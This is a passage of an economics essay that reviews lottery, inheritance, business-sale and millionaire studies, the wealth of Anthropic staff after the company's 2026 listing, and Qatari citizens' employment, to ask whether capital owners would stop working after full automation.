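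Golosov and colleagues found that households that won between $30,000 and $300,000 in a lottery cut their earnings by more than $5.50 for each $100 won, while those that won over $1 million cut theirs by less than $1 per $100. Estimates of how much wealth would lead a household to stop working therefore vary widely depending on which group's response they are based on.

| Estimate used | Less earned per year for each $100 won | Prize at which $70,000 of earnings would reach zero |
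| --- | --- | --- |
| American wins of $30,000 to $300,000 | More than $5.50 | Less than $1.3 million |
| All American wins | $2.34 | $3.0 million |
| Swedish wins | $1.31 | $5.4 million |
| American wins above $1 million | Less than $1 | More than $7 million |

The low figure for the largest prizes could mean that very rich winners like to keep working, or equally that nearly all of them quit, because winners cannot give up more than they earn. A woman who earns $34,500 and quits after winning $5 million gives up only 69 cents in earnings per $100 won. If she had won $1 million, the figure would be $3.45.

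The straight line also gives contradictory results for large prizes. The average winner earned $34,541 and lost about $2.29 of wages for each $100 won, so a $1.5 million prize would reduce their wages to zero. But each $100,000 lowered the chance of having a job by only 3.7 percentage points, so almost a quarter of winners would still have jobs after winning that much.

Winners respond to prizes in very different ways, which an average doesn't show. Some people shorten their hours a little, others resign as soon as they can afford to, and some may like their work too much to stop, however large the prize. A few people who never stop would be enough to keep average earnings above zero, even if almost everyone else had retired. Researchers would need data on many winners of $5 million or $10 million to find out how common such people are.

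The best-known study of larger prizes is a survey by Guido Imbens, Donald Rubin and Bruce Sacerdote (2001). They wrote to people who had played the Massachusetts state lottery in the mid-1980s and matched the replies to earnings records. Their preferred estimate covers 194 people, and the median prize was about $750,000 in 2016 dollars. On average, these people earned about 11 cents less for each dollar of yearly prize income. For someone who received $50,000 a year for 20 years, that is roughly $5,000 less in earnings each year.

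This is weaker evidence that people keep working after a big win than it looks, because much of the apparent difference from other American winners comes from the method. Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote counted prizes before tax, looked only at the winner's own earnings and assumed a 10% annual return. A higher assumed return raises the prize's estimated annual value, so the same fall in earnings is a smaller share of it. When Golosov and colleagues made the same choices with their own data, their estimate fell from 52 cents to 13.

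The Massachusetts estimate also leaves out the largest prizes, which we could learn most from about retiring on a fortune. Cesarini and colleagues warn that the survey's results are somewhat sensitive to a few winners of more than $2 million and to how researchers adjust for winners who did not reply.

Even a perfect lottery study wouldn't determine how much capital an owner needs to stop working, because that also depends on the rate of return. If earnings fall in a straight line as unearned income rises, the household that earns $70,000 would stop working when its unearned income reached about $134,000 a year. That would take around $3 million if the money earned 2.5% a year and had to last about 40 years, but less than $900,000 if it earned 15% a year permanently.

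Lottery winners can still earn their old wages, and they become richer relative to their neighbours. If full automation cut wages to almost nothing, more owners of capital would stop working than lottery studies suggest. If it made all shareholders rich at once, scarce goods such as lakeside houses would be no easier for them to afford, and fewer might feel that they had enough.

### From a job to a business

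Someone whose wages fall may have left her job to start a company rather than to stop working, as Schumpeter's account of entrepreneurs would suggest. d'Astous, Mikhed and colleagues (2025), in *The Opposing Effects of Wealth on Younger and Older Entrepreneurs*, studied this possibility among lottery winners in a Canadian province. They matched winners to tax records that list their employers and the firms they owned, and examined whether people who won more changed their behaviour more.

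Lottery winners of all ages did less wage work. For each extra dollar they won, people aged 21 to 54 earned about 5 cents less in wages per year, and people aged 55 to 64 earned about 4 cents less.

| Effect of an extra $100,000 | Aged 21 to 54 | Aged 55 to 64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of having any wages | Down 5.5 points | Down 7.3 points |
| Chance of leaving wage work for at least five years | Up 2.1 points | Up 3.8 points |
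| Chance of owning an incorporated business | Up 1.5 points | Down 2.3 points |
| Chance of owning an unincorporated business | Up 1.4 points (weak evidence) | No clear change |

About 13% of all winners owned an incorporated business beforehand, so these changes in ownership are large. Older owners who kept their companies also tended to shrink them. Yearly sales fell by about $1.57 for each extra dollar won, and the companies became less likely to employ anyone. Older winners appear to have used the money to retire from both kinds of work.

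The study tested whether the younger people who gave up wages were the same ones who took up business. Among those whose wages had dropped by at least a fifth in a year, an extra $100,000 raised the chance of owning any kind of business by 4.6 percentage points. Younger people who already had savings or a private pension also became more likely to own a business, so a lack of startup money cannot fully explain the increase.

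This gives limited support to the view that wealth frees people to build things. About twice as many young winners left wage work as became business owners, so at least about half of those who left did not become owners. The young winners' incorporated companies did not sell more, make more profit or hire more people. The industry young winners moved into was property and rental, so some of the new entrepreneurs were probably landlords, who are close to rentiers.

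The prizes were also small, averaging 12,976 Canadian dollars, and the researchers treated anything above $350,000 as $350,000 to keep the biggest winners anonymous. The effects of an extra $100,000 are therefore estimated from a small number of people, and the study cannot show what someone with $10 million would do.

Results from other countries give Schumpeter's view less support. In the United States, Golosov and colleagues found that $100,000 in winnings raised an employee's chance of moving into self-employment by half a percentage point, but only into businesses that made $15,000 a year or less. In Sweden, winners became less likely to be self-employed.

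### Carnegie's conjecture

Inheritances involve far more money than lotteries. They equal 10% to 15% of national income in rich countries, while American lottery prizes equal about 0.25% of the country's output. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie warned that a large inheritance might lead an heir to "live a less useful and less worthy life", an idea economists call the Carnegie conjecture.

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, David Joulfaian and Harvey Rosen tested Carnegie's claim about inherited wealth on American heirs in 1993, and Arash Nekoei and David Seim tested it on Swedish heirs in 2023. In each study, more than four-fifths of the heirs had been working before they inherited. Both studies support Carnegie to the extent that heirs worked less afterward, and the reduction was larger in Sweden.

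The estimate in *Inheritance and Labor Supply* (Brülhart, Eyquem and colleagues, 2026) is about midway between those two. The researchers used tax records from the Swiss canton of Bern for 2002 to 2019, which cover 135,150 people who inherited at least 10,000 francs and 5,340 who won at least that much in a lottery. They compared people who inherited different amounts at the same age and in the same year, rather than heirs with non-heirs, because heirs come from richer families. This comparison should also reduce any distortion from grief, which might keep someone from working but should not depend much on the size of the estate.

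Heirs who inherited twice as much as other heirs earned about 3% less over the following five years, and lottery winners who won twice as much as other winners earned about 5.5% less. At the average amounts, close to 130,000 francs for heirs and slightly less for winners, that is 1.6 francs less pay a year for each 100 francs inherited and 2.9 francs less for each 100 won. The Swiss lottery figure is in the same range as the American one.

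Earnings fell most among people who received the money between the ages of 55 and 64. Among those over 60, nearly all of the drop came from early retirement. Brülhart and colleagues found no age group whose earnings clearly rose after a windfall, so any heirs who became more ambitious were outweighed by others who earned less.

Most of these heirs received too little to live on. *Behavioral Responses to Estate Taxation* (Lien, Wu and Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence on very wealthy families. It follows the children of Taiwanese people whose estates were probably in the top 0.5%, and compares them with children whose parents were between the 90th and 96th percentiles. The children were between 25 and 70 when the parent died, and all had worked at some point before then.

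In Taiwan, heirs to the largest estates received about $1.63 million more each than the others. About 89% of heirs had been working. Two years after the parent's death, the chance that an heir to one of the largest estates was working had fallen by 2.4 percentage points relative to the comparison group, and it stayed down for at least another two years. The drop was 0.16 points for each $100,000, compared with 3.7 points for American lottery winners. If the Taiwanese heirs had responded like the American winners, and the effect had grown in proportion to the amount, about 60 in every 100 would have stopped working because of the extra money, rather than two or three.

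This is good evidence that not everyone who has $1.6 million will soon quit their job, but it says less about the effect of being rich. The heirs were not poor before they inherited. They could have had years of gifts and a comfortable home, and those who wanted a life of leisure may already have chosen one. The comparison group also inherited money. And an heir counts as working if she has any pay at all, so the figures would not show a drop from full-time work to one day a month.

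The sizes of the inheritances are also uncertain, because Lien and colleagues assumed that families divided estates equally and relied on what families declared to the tax authorities. After Taiwan raised its estate tax in 2017, the declared inheritances of the richest heirs fell by an average of $1.38 million, but the drop in their employment after a parent's death was almost the same as before. The researchers conclude that families were hiding or reclassifying wealth that the heirs still received.

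### Money that people expect

Suppose a woman of 35 is confident that she will inherit $1 million at 55. She can save less for retirement, so she needs to earn less. She might choose an enjoyable job over a well-paid one, or work four days a week while her children are small. When the money arrives she may change nothing, because she has already adjusted her work and saving to it. Researchers who compared her earnings just before and just after the inheritance would then wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

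Brülhart and colleagues think this explains why Swiss heirs respond only about half as strongly as lottery winners. Heirs who also played the lottery responded no differently from other heirs, which counts against another explanation they considered, that people buy tickets because they dream of quitting and so winners are unusually ready to stop. Over all ages, the gap between heirs and winners could easily be due to chance because there were so few winners, but it is statistically clear between ages 55 and 64.

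To estimate how much expecting an inheritance reduces earnings before it arrives, the researchers modeled working life, assuming that people foresee three-quarters of what they will inherit. In this model, an inheritance reduces lifetime earnings by up to 31% of its value, compared with about 15% for a lottery win. An inheritance therefore reduces earnings less than a lottery win when it arrives but more over a lifetime, because people who expect it can start working less years earlier.

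Kindermann, Mayr and Sachs (2020), in *Inheritance Taxation and Wealth Effects on the Labor Supply of Heirs*, reached a similar conclusion with a model of the German economy. They also pointed out that people respond to the chance of an inheritance, even if they end up with nothing. Someone who expects to inherit a house, for example, may work less for years before learning that it was left to someone else.

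Direct evidence that people work less in anticipation of an inheritance is thin. Swiss heirs who were about to receive a large sum did not start to earn less than other heirs in the three years beforehand. This does not rule out much earlier choices, such as which career to follow, but it means that estimates of the effect's size depend on models. Brülhart and colleagues estimate that inheritances reduce the total amount of work in the economy by 0.5% to 1.9%, including what people do in anticipation. The reduction is small partly because much of the money goes to people near or past retirement.

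Shareholders who expect automation to make them rich resemble heirs more than lottery winners. If they are confident enough, they could save less and work less for years before the returns arrive, while their jobs still pay well and their employers still need them. This would be riskier for them than for most heirs, because a parent's estate is usually easier to predict than the return on capital after full automation.

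## What business owners, top earners and millionaires do

Few lottery winners or heirs receive enough money to be nearly as rich as the people who own most of the capital. Tax records and surveys suggest that most rich people of working age still work. But many of them would lose most of their income if they stopped today, so they might not keep working if machines could earn that income for them.

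### Owners who live on profit

*Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2019) used American tax records from 2001 to 2014 to link 11 million firms to their owners. The firms are "pass-through" businesses, which pay no corporate income tax. Their owners pay personal tax on the profit instead. In 2014, more than 69% of the top 1% of earners and more than 84% of the top 0.1% received some income from such a business.

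A typical firm owned by someone in the top 0.1% is a car dealership, a drinks distributor or a large law firm, with about $20 million in sales and 100 employees. Those in the rest of the top 1% more often own a medical practice or a small consultancy. Owners usually get most of their business income from a single firm, which they own alone or with one or two others. They are about as old as highly paid employees and tend to be much younger than people who own more passive kinds of capital.

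Smith and colleagues wanted to know how much of a business owner's profit, such as a car dealer's, is a return on her "human capital", even though it looks like income from capital. They define human capital very broadly as everything about an owner that she cannot hand over to a buyer, including the hours she works, her contacts, her reputation and her skill at recruiting and keeping staff. It also includes her ability to extract rents, meaning income she gets without producing anything extra, for example through well-placed friends. The firm's machines, patents, brand and market position do not count, because the firm would still have them if she left.

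### What happens to profits when an owner leaves

The researchers couldn't force randomly chosen owners to leave their firms, which would be the ideal experiment, so they studied owners who died before the age of 65. They found 765 firms in which this happened between 2005 and 2010. Each of these owners had held at least a fifth of the firm and had an income above $1 million in the year before they died.

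For comparison, the researchers picked 64,612 firms in which no owner had died. Each was in the same industry as a firm that had lost an owner, with the same legal form, similar sales, and an owner of similar age and income. Profits in the two groups moved in parallel for the four years before the death. Profits at the firms that lost an owner then fell immediately and were still down four years later.

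To compare firms of different sizes, the researchers divided each firm's profit by the number of workers it had before the death. Four years later, the firms that had lost an owner were making $20,591 less per worker than they otherwise would have. Comparison firms were making $38,401, so the drop was about 54%. But the people who died had owned only 65.7% of their firms on average, and the other owners may have kept working. Smith and colleagues therefore divided 54% by 0.657 and estimated that profit would fall by 82% if all the owners' human capital disappeared.

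An owner's death can also damage a firm in other ways, such as through shock or legal disputes. To check this, the researchers looked at owners who died at 75 or older and found no clear effect on profits. They also studied 5,312 firms whose owners appeared to retire, meaning that the firm paid wages to at least one owner for four years in a row and then to none for two years. Profits fell by 83% on the same adjusted basis. Some of these retirements were not real, since 13% of the firms were paying an owner again four years later.

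| Event | Firms | Fall in profit before the adjustment | Fall after the adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner died before 65 | 765 | 54% | 82% |
| – owned more than half | 426 | 66% | 76% |
| – owned half or less | 339 | 37% | 95% |
| Owner died at 75 or older | 725 | No clear fall | No clear fall |
| Owners retired | 5,312 | 62% | 83% |
| – owned more than half | 3,863 | 64% | 72% |
| – owned half or less | 1,449 | 56% | 140% |

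The adjustment assumes that owners contribute in proportion to their shares. This often seems to be wrong, since the 140% fall in the last row would mean that a profitable firm made a large loss once all its owners had retired. A partner with 40% of the shares may have been doing most of the work. The adjusted figures for majority owners are more believable because the adjustment changes them less. Averaging across three income groups, Smith and colleagues conclude that about three-quarters of top owners' profit comes from their human capital, and even the unadjusted figures imply more than half.

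This doesn't mean the economy loses three-quarters of what these firms produce. Suppose a dealer's firm makes $1 million a year and she pays herself no salary, which saves tax. If she retires and hires a manager for $600,000, the profit falls to $400,000 even if the firm sells just as many cars. If software could replace the manager for a small fee, she could retire and keep nearly all of the $1 million. Earlier studies found that professional chief executives changed operating profits by only 10% to 25%. Those studies often compared one manager with the next rather than measuring the full value of having a manager. Many also looked at large public companies, which may depend less on any one person.

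If three-quarters of this profit is counted as pay for work, most top earners are working people. Among Americans with incomes above $1 million, only 35% get most of their income from wages, but 67% get most of it from wages and human capital combined. According to a summary published with the Smith and colleagues working paper, more than 70% of those whose income comes mainly from human capital are under 60.

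### Hours that money alone could explain

These owners have high incomes because they work, and they would give up most of that income by leaving, so their decision to keep working doesn't show that wealth fails to make people stop.

Suppose the dealer's firm makes $1.6 million a year, of which $400,000 would continue without her. The other $1.2 million depends on her work. In the logarithmic model of hours, a person with a *b* of 1 earns that much if her potential pay for working every waking hour is $2.8 million:

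*h* = (1 − 0.4/2.8)/2 = 0.43

She is one of the highest earners in the country and works 43% of her waking time, or about 48 hours a week, which is more than most employees work. But her taste for free time is quite ordinary, since a *b* of 1 is close to that of the average American lottery winner. The formula includes no satisfaction from work beyond the money.

Top earners' long hours are weak evidence for Schumpeter's view that entrepreneurs work for the joy of creating and winning. They may well enjoy their work, but they are also very well paid for it. A top earner who worked only for the money would quit the same day if automation made her skills worthless and her firm still paid her $400,000.

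The deaths of older owners fit this interpretation. Those who died at 75 or older still owned about 60% of their firms on average, yet profits did not noticeably change after their deaths. Most had probably handed over the work while keeping their shares, and so were living much as rentiers do, though many had reached an age when most people have retired.

### How millionaires spend their time

Smeets, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Time Use and Happiness of Millionaires*, surveyed wealthy people in the Netherlands. In their first survey, 863 affluent people and 1,232 members of the general population described what they had done the previous day. The two groups spent the same amount of time working. According to figures in Business Insider, this was 16% to 19% of their time, or 27 to 32 hours a week if the percentages are shares of the whole week.

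The groups differed more in how they spent their free time. The millionaires did more volunteering, exercise and other active leisure. They spent 24.3% of their time on passive leisure, such as resting and watching television, compared with 30.2% for the general population. In a second survey, of 690 affluent people and 306 others, the affluent group reported more control over what they did at work.

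Some rich people may keep working partly because they have control over their tasks. A surgeon who can refuse the night shift, or an owner who can delegate her accounts, gives up less by working than someone who must follow orders. In the model, this would count as a higher *m*, the satisfaction from work itself. Wealth may help people gain this control, because those with savings can insist on better conditions. American lottery winners similarly moved to lower-paying employers, apparently for more pleasant work. But people may also have become rich in jobs that already gave them control, and the Dutch surveys cannot separate these explanations.

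According to Skelin (2020) in *Millionaires are happier*, the researchers warned that the gap between rich and poor is smaller in the Netherlands than in some other countries, and that the Dutch government actively promotes sport. They thought the difference in time use might be larger in a more unequal country.

A group in which everyone works 30 hours a week also has the same average as one in which half the people work 60 hours and the rest have retired. German data suggest that millionaires are a milder version of the second group. *Millionaires under the Microscope* (Schröder, Bartels and colleagues, 2020) covers the roughly 1.5% of German adults with at least €1 million. IamExpat's *Germany's richest 10 percent owns two-thirds of its wealth* reports that millionaires work an average of 47 hours a week, about 10 more than the rest of the population. About a third of the millionaires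 are retired, and 5% do not work at all.

The 47-hour figure apparently covers only the millionaires who work, since the Berlin School of Economics account of the same research compares them with other working people. If the 5% are separate from the retired third, about 62% of the millionaires work, and the average for all the millionaires is about 29 hours a week, which is within the Dutch range. The German and Dutch results may therefore reflect the same pattern, in which many rich people have stopped working and the rest work long hours.

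About 73% of the German millionaires are self-employed, and nearly half of those run businesses with at least ten employees. The researchers link the millionaires' long hours to this self-employment. Carsten Schröder told reporters that the data did not support the idea that rich people live off their money without working.

The way the survey found its millionaires may have biased this result. In *Improving the Coverage of the Top-Wealth Population in the Socio-Economic Panel (SOEP)*, Schröder and colleagues found very wealthy people through company shareholder records, because nearly all very wealthy people have some money in a business. A woman who sold her company at 50 and put the proceeds in an index fund would not be in those records, so the survey could miss many of the people who stopped working after they sold.

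German millionaires are more satisfied with their lives than other people, scoring 8.2 out of 10 compared with 7.6 for the next wealth group. But The Local reports that they are less satisfied with their leisure time, which the researchers attribute to their workload. This counts against the idea that they simply prefer work to leisure, since at least some of them seem to want more time off than they take. They may work this much for money, out of a sense of duty or because their firm would struggle without them, and full automation would affect each of those reasons differently.

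### Owners who sell

When an owner sells her firm, she no longer has to run it to keep its value. In the two best studies of sellers, few used the money to start another company, which suggests that love of building companies isn't why most owners work.

Moon and Wu used Canadian tax records from 2001 to 2019 to follow 6,620 people who each owned part of a single private company and sold their whole stake. They compared each seller with a similar owner who sold at least five years later. Before the sale, 73% of the sellers had wage income. Afterwards, this share averaged 6.4 percentage points lower over the next four years than it would otherwise have been, and wages were 11% lower.

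| Age of the seller | Change in the chance of having wages | Change in wage income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 to 34 | −5% | −7% |
| 35 to 44 | −3% | −1% |
| 45 to 54 | −7% | −10% |
| 55 to 64 | −20% | −29% |
| 65 or older | −33% | −25% |

The changes are relative to the level before the sale, and the wage figures for the two oldest groups are very uncertain. Most younger sellers kept working, while many older ones retired. When Moon and Wu followed a smaller group for eight years instead of four, the sellers had not gone back to work.

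The sellers were also 2.8 percentage points less likely than the comparison owners to have a new business. The gap was widest among the youngest, mainly because young owners who had not yet sold were starting additional firms. Moon and Wu describe the sellers as choosing a "quiet life".

This is the strongest evidence that owners stop when they can, but it has several weaknesses. One is that the typical seller was not rich. The average company had a book value (assets minus debts) of about 35,000 Canadian dollars, and the average seller owned 38% of it and had a total income of about $64,000 before the sale. Many sellers could not have lived for long on the proceeds, so some of those who stopped must have had other savings, a pension or a spouse with a job.

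The study also counts someone as working only if she receives wages. An owner paid entirely in dividends would count as not working before the sale, however hard she worked. A seller who became a self-employed consultant might count as not working afterwards.

It is also hard to tell whether the money caused owners to stop working. Dividing the fall in employment by the firms' book value suggests that each $100,000 reduces the chance of working by 18 percentage points, compared with 3.7 points for American lottery winners. That is far too large to be the effect of the money alone. Book values understate what buyers paid, and many owners probably sold as part of a plan to retire. Moon and Wu therefore call their results descriptive and make no claim about cause.

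They also looked at 2,030 sellers who owned at least two businesses. These people were much richer, with an average total income of about $921,000 a year. Their chance of having wages fell by only about 5%, from 79%, and their wages did not clearly change. These owners are more like the people who would own the robots, so their behaviour gives some support to the view that the wealthiest keep working. But they still had at least one other company to run, so selling one was not much like retiring. These sellers too were less likely than the comparison owners to have a new business afterwards.

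Private equity firms, which use investors' money to buy whole companies, often pay the companies' owners much larger sums. *Buyouts with Payouts* (Isen, Richmond and colleagues, 2025), a study of American tax data, found that owners who also worked in their firms made extremely large capital gains in the year of the buyout. Their employment and earnings then fell much more than those of other staff. The study found little sign that these owners started new companies, and their business income stayed lower for years.

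This evidence is more relevant than the Canadian study to people who can easily afford to stop working, but not every owner who left did so by choice. The new owners may have wanted their own managers, and sellers often have to promise not to compete with the firm they sold. Someone who cannot open a rival dealership for five years may look retired while she waits to start again. Business income would also be expected to fall after a sale, whatever the seller did next. The absence of new firms is stronger evidence that sellers chose to stop working, because a person who loves building companies could usually start one in another industry.

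These findings suggest that founders who sell one company and immediately start another are unusual among business owners, even if they are common among well-known entrepreneurs. The findings do not refute Schumpeter, because he was writing about people who introduce new products and methods, which most owners of car dealerships and dental practices have never done.

### Who becomes rich, and who gets noticed

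People who like work are more likely to become rich by working, so self-made millionaires are a poor guide to what other people would do with the same money. Smith and colleagues found that more than three-quarters of the top earners aged 32 to 34 had parents outside the top 1%, and called them self-made. This is a broad definition, since it includes people whose parents were in the top 2%. Most of today's top earners have therefore gone through some kind of selection.

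Suppose that out of 10,000 people, 2,000 would work however rich they became, and 8,000 would stop as soon as they could afford to. If 5% of the first group and 1% of the second get rich through their own efforts, there will be 100 rich people who never stop working and 80 who do. In a survey of the self-made rich, 56% would be people who never stop working. But if automation made all 10,000 people rich, only 20% would keep working.

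The selection gets stronger as fortunes grow. At a 5% return, the engineer in the logarithmic model, with a *b* of 1, stops work once she has $6 million. She then spends her returns, so her fortune stops growing. With the same potential pay, only someone with a *b* below 0.12 would still be working at $50 million. If people built up their fortunes by saving their pay, nearly everyone with $50 million would care unusually little about free time, because the others would have stopped working before they had that much.

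There is some direct evidence that millionaires are more conscientious, extroverted, open, emotionally stable and willing to take risks than the general population. It comes from *Millionaires more risk-tolerant and emotionally stable* (SOEP, 2022), which used data from the Socio-Economic Panel (SOEP), a large German household survey. Conscientious people may find it harder to do nothing all day. Money may also change people's personalities, since being wealthy makes it easier to stay calm and take risks.

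Today's billionaires have an unusual love of work, which is a reason to think that many of them would keep working. Selection bias is a problem only when someone uses their behavior to predict what other people would do, such as a nurse with $500,000 in shares after full automation, or the billionaires' grandchildren.

The second distortion is that rich people who keep working get more publicity than those who quit. Warren Buffett was famous for working into his nineties, but few people hear about someone who sold a software firm at 45 and now sails most of the year. Suppose 100 founders each have $100 million, and 60 quit while 40 carry on. If journalists write about each of the 60 once, when she sells, and about each of the 40 every year, then after ten years there will be 60 articles about people who quit and 400 about people who kept going. A reader who judged by the number of articles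 would think that 87% of these founders keep working, when the true figure is 40%.

Owners who would never retire are less likely to sell, so studies of sellers such as Moon and Wu's include too few of them. The German survey probably includes too many, because it found millionaires through the companies they still owned. The share of all wealthy owners who would stop working likely falls between the estimates from the two kinds of study, which are far apart.

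### Newly rich staff at an AI company

A better test would suddenly make many people rich while they were still young and in well-paid jobs. Something close to this happened on November 19, 2026, when Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, first sold shares to the public, at $83 each. *Anthropic's IPO* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million per person.

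The average is misleading because people who joined early own far more than the rest. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) relays estimates that nearly every employee became a millionaire, up to 2,800 had more than $10 million, and 600 had more than $100 million. Fore gives at least 400 for the last group. If those figures are right, about half the staff have $10 million or more. At a 4% return, $10 million would bring in $400,000 a year, so most of these people would no longer have a financial reason to work.

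Anthropic employees cannot yet spend most of the wealth they hold in company shares. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day, and may sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. International Business Times' *Anthropic's IPO Creates About 5,100 Paper Millionaires* (2026) reports that vesting schedules and lock-ups restrict the rest, and that some employees may have to wait years for the full value. Reuters' *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* reports that, before the listing, the company also considered making ordinary employees sell through trading plans set up in advance.

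An employee with $10 million could therefore have sold $1 million of shares at once, which would give her $40,000 a year before tax at 4%. After the earnings report she could have $4.5 million in cash and $180,000 a year, which many people would happily retire on.

Vesting and lock-ups affect her decision differently. A lock-up stops her from selling for a while, whether or not she stays in her job. With vesting, she receives some of her shares only if she is still employed on a certain date. Unvested shares are pay for future work, so in the model they belong in *w*, not *y*. If half of her $10 million vests evenly over the next four years, she is earning $1.25 million a year on top of her salary. If she stayed for that, we would learn almost nothing about whether she likes the work.

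The share price has also moved a lot, from $111.50 at the first trade to $81.91 at the close on November 24 (Novaknown, *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened*, 2026). A cautious employee might wait to resign until she has sold enough shares to be financially secure.

The company's seven founders can already afford to stop working. Each sold about $280 million of shares at the listing, which would provide about $11 million a year at 4%, and kept a stake worth around $20 billion. Cameron notes that they had probably been billionaires since private investors put money into the company the year before. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei was still chief executive and Daniela Amodei still president.

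The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Those who keep that promise are not working to spend the money themselves or to keep as much of it as possible. They could still be working for influence, to have more to give away, or because they think the company's work is important. But seven founders of one of the world's most valuable companies are an extremely selected group.

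The other employees are more informative because much of their wealth came from a jump in the value of their shares, so they did not have to keep working past $6 million to reach $50 million. The company had granted their stock options at an average of $2.91 a share, so each option was worth about $80 at the offer price. But Fore reports that the company has increasingly tried to hire people who care more about the work than the money. If that succeeded, its employees will be less likely to quit than those at an ordinary firm.

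Little is known about Anthropic employees' plans. Kanchwala (2026), in *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth*, summarises a New York Times report in which many employees hoped to buy family homes or support relatives, and some were considering donations worth millions. They could do all of this without leaving their jobs. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that many would leave. Two weeks of trading is too short to tell whether they will, especially as staff have been able to sell only a tenth of their shares.

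Departures will be easier to interpret after the larger sales in 2027 if researchers also record what people do next. An engineer who leaves to start a company is still working and would count as evidence for Schumpeter's view, while one who has no job or company two years after leaving would count as evidence against it.

Researchers could learn most by comparing engineers who joined in the same role a year apart. They do similar work for similar salaries, but the earlier hires may have many times as much stock, so a difference in how often the two groups quit would be evidence of how money affects that decision. The comparison would be imperfect, because people who joined when the company was small may have cared more about its aims. It would still show better than any existing study what skilled people in their prime do with $50 million that they did not spend a lifetime pursuing.

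## Whole groups that have lived on unearned income

Lottery studies can't show how people would behave if many others stopped needing to work at the same time, because a lottery win changes one person's income and leaves everyone else's habits the same. A lottery winner still lives among people who go to work. Her friends are busy on weekdays, strangers ask what she does, and her parents may disapprove if she does nothing. Full automation could free every owner of capital from needing to work at about the same time. Her friends would then be at home too, and idleness might stop looking odd.

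Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 20 would work whatever the others did, 40 would stop as soon as they could afford to, and 40 would keep working as long as at least 70 of the 100 were working. If researchers gave a fortune to a few of them at random, about 60% of the recipients would keep working. If all 100 became rich together, the 40 who wanted to stop would do so, leaving 60 at work. The 40 who needed at least 70 people working would then stop too, leaving 20. But if they needed only 50, they would stay, and the experiment would have correctly predicted what the whole group did. Nobody knows which threshold is closer to how people would behave.

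Attitudes may also change between generations, as they did in Barnett and colleagues' history of child labour. Parents now find it shocking that a seven-year-old should earn her keep. *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism* (Doepke and Zilibotti, 2008) proposes a general theory that parents shape their children's tastes to suit the family's source of income. Before the Industrial Revolution, middle-class families needed effort, skill and experience to earn a living, so they developed patience and a work ethic. Upper-class families lived on rents and developed a refined taste for leisure. If wages became negligible, parents would have less reason to teach diligence, though they might still teach thrift, because a family's standing would depend on how much it saved. The first owners to stop needing wages would have grown up expecting to work, so the full effect might take decades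 to appear.

### Qatar's citizens

Barnett and colleagues compare humanity after full automation to the citizens of Qatar, with robots in place of the country's migrant workers. Migrants make up about 94% of Qatar's workforce, and most government welfare benefits go only to citizens. Citizens can retire at 50, and the minimum pension is worth more than $5,700 a month.

Most Qatari men nevertheless have jobs. GLMM's *Qatar*, a set of tables from a research programme on Gulf migration, reports the results of the government's 2024 labour force survey. The results confirm the 94%, but also show that 127,349 of the 233,630 citizens aged 15 or over were employed. That is 55%, not far below the rate of about 60% for American adults.

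| Main activity of Qatari citizens aged 15 or over | Men | Women | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employed | 66% | 44% | 55% |
| Student | 21% | 25% | 23% |
| Housewife | 0% | 24% | 12% |
| Retired | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Disabled, unemployed or other | 3% | 2% | 3% |

Excluding students, 83% of Qatari men and 58% of Qatari women had a job. Only 1.4% of citizens were in the category for people who can work but don't want to, which also includes some miscellaneous cases. According to GLMM, employed Qataris worked an average of 39 hours a week, compared with 48 for foreigners.

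The kind of job matters more than these totals. About 70% of working Qataris are in government departments and another 12% are in companies that the state owns outright, according to GLMM. Private firms employ nearly 1.8 million people in Qatar, of whom 10,223 are citizens. In Kuwait, about 80% of working citizens have government jobs, The Times Kuwait reports. Qataris average 38 or 39 hours a week in every occupation from senior manager to labourer, while foreigners' averages range from 43 to 50. This suggests that many Qataris work a standard government week whatever the job requires.

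Much of this employment may be a way of sharing out oil and gas income. In the logarithmic model of hours, how a government shares out the same amount of money can determine whether anyone works. Suppose a citizen has a *b* of 1, her work would be worth $60,000 a year if she worked every waking hour, and the state has $60,000 of oil money for each citizen. If the state sends her a cheque, her unearned income equals her potential pay, so she stops working. If it adds the money to the salaries of citizens who turn up, she has no unearned income and works half her waking hours. Her work is then worth $30,000, and the oil money brings her salary to $90,000.

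Oil money paid as salary therefore belongs in *w*, not *y*, as do the unvested shares of Anthropic's staff. Part of the pension also belongs in *w*, because the survey defines retired people as those who receive a pension for earlier work. That pension gives a Qatari who wants a comfortable life at 50 a good reason to take a government job at 25.

It is hard to tell how many of the jobs exist mainly to share oil income with citizens. The share of adult citizens doing work that an employer needed could be anywhere from about 10%, if all the jobs in government departments and state companies exist mainly for that purpose, to 55%, if none do. Government departments include public schools and hospitals, and they employ 77,291 foreigners. The state has no reason to share oil income with foreigners, so the departments must have real work to do, although the foreigners may be doing most of it.

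Qatar's government seems to think that too many citizens work for the state. *Ministry of Labour unveils National Strategy*, from the Government Communications Office, sets out plans to move 16,000 citizens into private firms by 2030 and to keep government employment at "sustainable" levels. The government also wants the share of citizens who work or look for work to rise from 54% to 58%, which suggests that a government may want its citizens to work even if it can afford to let them stop.

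Qatar provides little support for the idea that security turns people into entrepreneurs. According to GLMM, 3,177 working Qataris are employers and 49 work for themselves, together 2.5% of all working Qataris. A civil servant who owns a shop on the side probably counts as an employee, so the number of owners may be much higher. But a safe government salary also gives people a reason not to risk starting a company.

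Qatar's employment rate is a poor forecast of what shareholders would do after full automation, because they would receive dividends whether or not they showed up to a job. A Qatari teacher or engineer also does work that the country would otherwise have to pay a foreigner to do. If machines did that work better, her job might survive as a custom, but her employer would no longer gain anything from her work.

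### Living on property in Britain

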